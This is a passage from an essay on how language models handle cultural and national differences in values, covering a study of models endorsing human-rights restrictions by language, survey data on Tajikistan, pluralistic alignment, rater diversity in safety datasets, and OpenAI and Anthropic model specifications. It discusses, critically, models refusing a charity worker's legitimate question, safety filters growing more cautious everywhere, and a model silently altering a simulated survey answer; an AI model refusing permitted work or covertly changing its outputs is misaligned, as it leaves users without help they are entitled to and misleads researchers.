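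A model's support for human rights can also change with the language of the conversation. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration. They translated these into seven other languages and asked eleven models for their opinions. GPT-4.1 then rated each written reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

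Most models were more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 changed the most, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. The scenarios described the same government action and the same people in every language, so they gave no reason for a different answer.

Machine translation may have caused some of the difference. Samway and colleagues used Google Translate for the scenarios and translated the replies back into English before rating them. They found that the scenarios kept their meaning when translated back, though they advise extra caution about Zulu.

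A higher score isn't always a failure, either, because the declaration allows laws to limit rights to protect public order or other people's rights. A model can therefore support a curfew after an earthquake without rejecting the declaration. The models did endorse restrictions more readily after natural disasters than during civil unrest.

Still, it is hard to find a principle that would justify the difference between languages. People who think rights are universal will object that Hindi speakers get weaker support for them, while those who want models to respect local values will object that nobody asked Hindi speakers what they think. The study's only human comparison came from four people who judged 20 scenarios.

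### Describing, simulating and advising

Whether a model should reproduce national differences depends on the request. If a charity worker asks what share of people in Tajikistan think wife-beating is sometimes justifiable, the survey result is the answer. If a researcher asks a model to answer the World Values Survey as 1,000 Tajikistanis, the survey result is the standard for judging the simulation. If a woman in Dushanbe asks what to do about a husband who hits her, the survey result is at most background.

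Refusing to answer the charity worker is hard to defend, but giving a false answer is worse. If the model answers that nearly everyone in Tajikistan rejects wife-beating, a charity may decide that it has no work to do there. This would most hurt the women whom the socially desirable answer was meant to protect. After a refusal, the charity worker at least knows to look elsewhere, but after a false figure they have no sign that they need to.

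The best argument for withholding the figure is that people copy what they believe others do. A man who learns that most of his compatriots accept wife-beating may feel freer to hit his wife. When Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott told young Saudi men how many of their peers supported women working outside the home, the men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs. Accurate information weakened a restrictive norm there because the men had overestimated its support, but it could strengthen acceptance of violence where a majority does approve of it.

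But a model can deal with this risk without changing the figure. It can add that many people disagree, and explain the law and how the violence affects women. It should also make clear that the figure is based on what people told interviewers.

Simulating a survey respondent is close to describing one. If a model answers 6 on a ten-point scale as a 50-year-old man from Khujand, it is predicting his answer, and a researcher who reads the 6 knows that. Repeating a hateful opinion at length in the man's voice is riskier, because someone could copy the text and use it as propaganda. A developer could reasonably let the model give the number but have it refuse to write the longer text. The developer shouldn't let the model change the 6 to a 1 without saying so, because the researcher can count refusals but has no way to see that an answer was changed.

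A model's resistance to adopting an assigned view can be useful in one task and a problem in another. Samway and colleagues told models to act as a staunch defender of government authority, and separately as a defender of individual rights. In English, switching between these instructions moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4 changed least, scoring only 2.4 even as a defender of government authority. Samway and colleagues treat this as resistance to manipulation, which is good in an adviser, but it also makes Claude a poor simulator for a researcher who wants to know how an authoritarian official would answer.

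Declining to endorse the local majority view is easiest to defend when a model is giving advice. A woman in Dushanbe who is being hit needs to know how her family, neighbours and police are likely to react. Local opinion affects those reactions, but it doesn't determine whether she deserves to be hit. A model can use accurate information about Tajikistan to help her plan and still tell her that the violence is wrong.

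### Universal rights as a minimum

Those who want universal rights to be a minimum standard argue that rights exist to protect people from their own governments and neighbours, and that a right cannot do this if it disappears when most people in a country oppose it. On this view, a model may adapt its advice to local customs about marriage or religion, but it should never recommend violence or legal inequality.

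A common objection to using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard is that it is Western. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on it. But African, Arab and South-East Asian states have since adopted their own charters, and Zhou and colleagues found most of the articles fundamentally similar. The African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the South-East Asian and Arab charters give more weight to state sovereignty and local values.

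In practice, the minimum settles few of the questions on which models flatten differences. It clearly rules out wife-beating, but the 1948 text doesn't explicitly mention euthanasia, prostitution or sexual orientation. Governments therefore still dispute what it implies about homosexuality, the topic on which countries differ most. Even two members of Zhou's team, working from the same text, disagreed on 12% of answers. One dispute was whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference.

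Models also apply the standard unevenly. Every model that Samway and colleagues tested accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as a fair trial. The declaration presents all these rights as indivisible. A developer who trains a model to "respect human rights" may therefore also be teaching it a contested ranking of those rights.

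### Pluralism about reasonable disagreement

Pluralists start from the questions that the minimum leaves open, such as divorce, euthanasia and how much children owe their parents. Thoughtful people who know the facts still disagree about these. A company has no special authority to settle them for its users, and if its model always favours one side, the model may gradually narrow the range of views people hold.

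*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. A *steerably* pluralistic model takes a particular perspective when asked. A *distributionally* pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

A researcher simulating a country needs the distribution of its people's answers, while someone seeking advice about euthanasia may be better served by the range of views. Using the distribution for advice would be absurd, because if 30% of a population accepted wife-beating, the model would have to side with the husband in 30% of conversations about it.

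One objection to pluralism is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if developers decide, their values will shape the answers again. I don't think pluralists can avoid this entirely. Most would exclude answers that defend violence, which brings back something like the universal minimum. They can make the decision less parochial by asking a wider range of people.

#### Who decides what is harmful

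How much difference a wider range of people would make is partly an empirical question. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for datasets in which people rate content for safety. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters into cultural zones, using a map of countries that draws on the WVS.

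In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was usually small. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6% on average, but by 18.5% in one image dataset.

They also looked for items that only one of four broad cultural groups would judge unsafe. In one example, a comment told the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from traditional countries that emphasise self-expression found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular countries that emphasise self-expression did. In another, a post congratulated Uganda on "fighting back" against homosexuality. It seemed harmful to 11 of 15 raters from secular countries that emphasise self-expression, but to only one of five from secular countries that emphasise security.

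In most datasets, groups of raters disagreed about the safety of roughly 10% of items. This is probably an overestimate, because the threshold for disagreement is low. When only two groups have enough ratings, an item qualifies if two of three raters in one group call it unsafe and none of three in the other does. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

Saakyan and colleagues describe these items as unsafe content that a less diverse group of raters would miss. Their method counts only these misses as errors. If a developer blocks whatever any one group finds unsafe, Swedes lose criticism of the Church because Mexicans object to it, and models become more cautious everywhere. A more diverse group of raters could then flatten cultural differences more. To avoid this, a developer would have to let the model respond differently to different users or allow some offensive content.

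### Minorities within a country

In Tajikistan, 23% of people say that wife-beating is never justified, which is a reason to distrust any model that gives "the Tajik view". Zhou and colleagues note that the WVS represents mainstream views in a country, not all of them. A model that adopts each country's majority position may look culturally sensitive while leaving out the people who disagree most with their neighbours, such as a feminist in Dushanbe or a gay man in Cairo. Tuning on survey answers can have this effect, since several tuned models gave the same answer for nearly everyone in a country.

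Defenders of local values can reply that uniform liberal answers exclude minority views too. For example, a model may tell a devout Calvinist in the Netherlands that the majority Dutch opinion on sex before marriage is the only reasonable position. The reply is fair, and it strengthens the case against giving everyone the same answer, whether national or global.

When a model describes a country's views, it can avoid much of the problem by giving the whole distribution of answers. "About a quarter say never" shows a minority that an average of 3 or 4 would hide. Reporting the distribution won't help groups too small to appear in a national sample, or people who don't tell interviewers their real views.

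For advice, the objection is a reason to ask users what they value instead of inferring it from their country. The small effect of cultural zone in Saakyan and colleagues' data also supports asking, because where people come from only weakly predicts what they will find harmful. People seeking help with a family conflict may have come to a chatbot because they disagree with those around them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

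OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The latest version, from October 2026, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and the update adds a default to follow them.

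OpenAI seems to allow for local norms only within universal limits. The section on red lines in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the 2026 update left the red lines unchanged.

OpenAI is wary of going much further. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. But Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", which is a good argument against refusing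 the charity worker.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and virtue than the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz describes as a set of principles and rules of action. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The constitution is explicit that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not imply agreement with it. The same reasoning applies to reporting what Tajikistanis told the WVS.

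These are statements of intent, and models don't always follow them. The Claude model that gave clear recommendations on most family and gender dilemmas came out before this constitution, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the new wording works. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

The new Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. When advising a user in Dushanbe, a model could do this by assuming that she shares her country's majority view, or that she would reject it if she thought about it longer. The model could avoid both mistakes by asking her.
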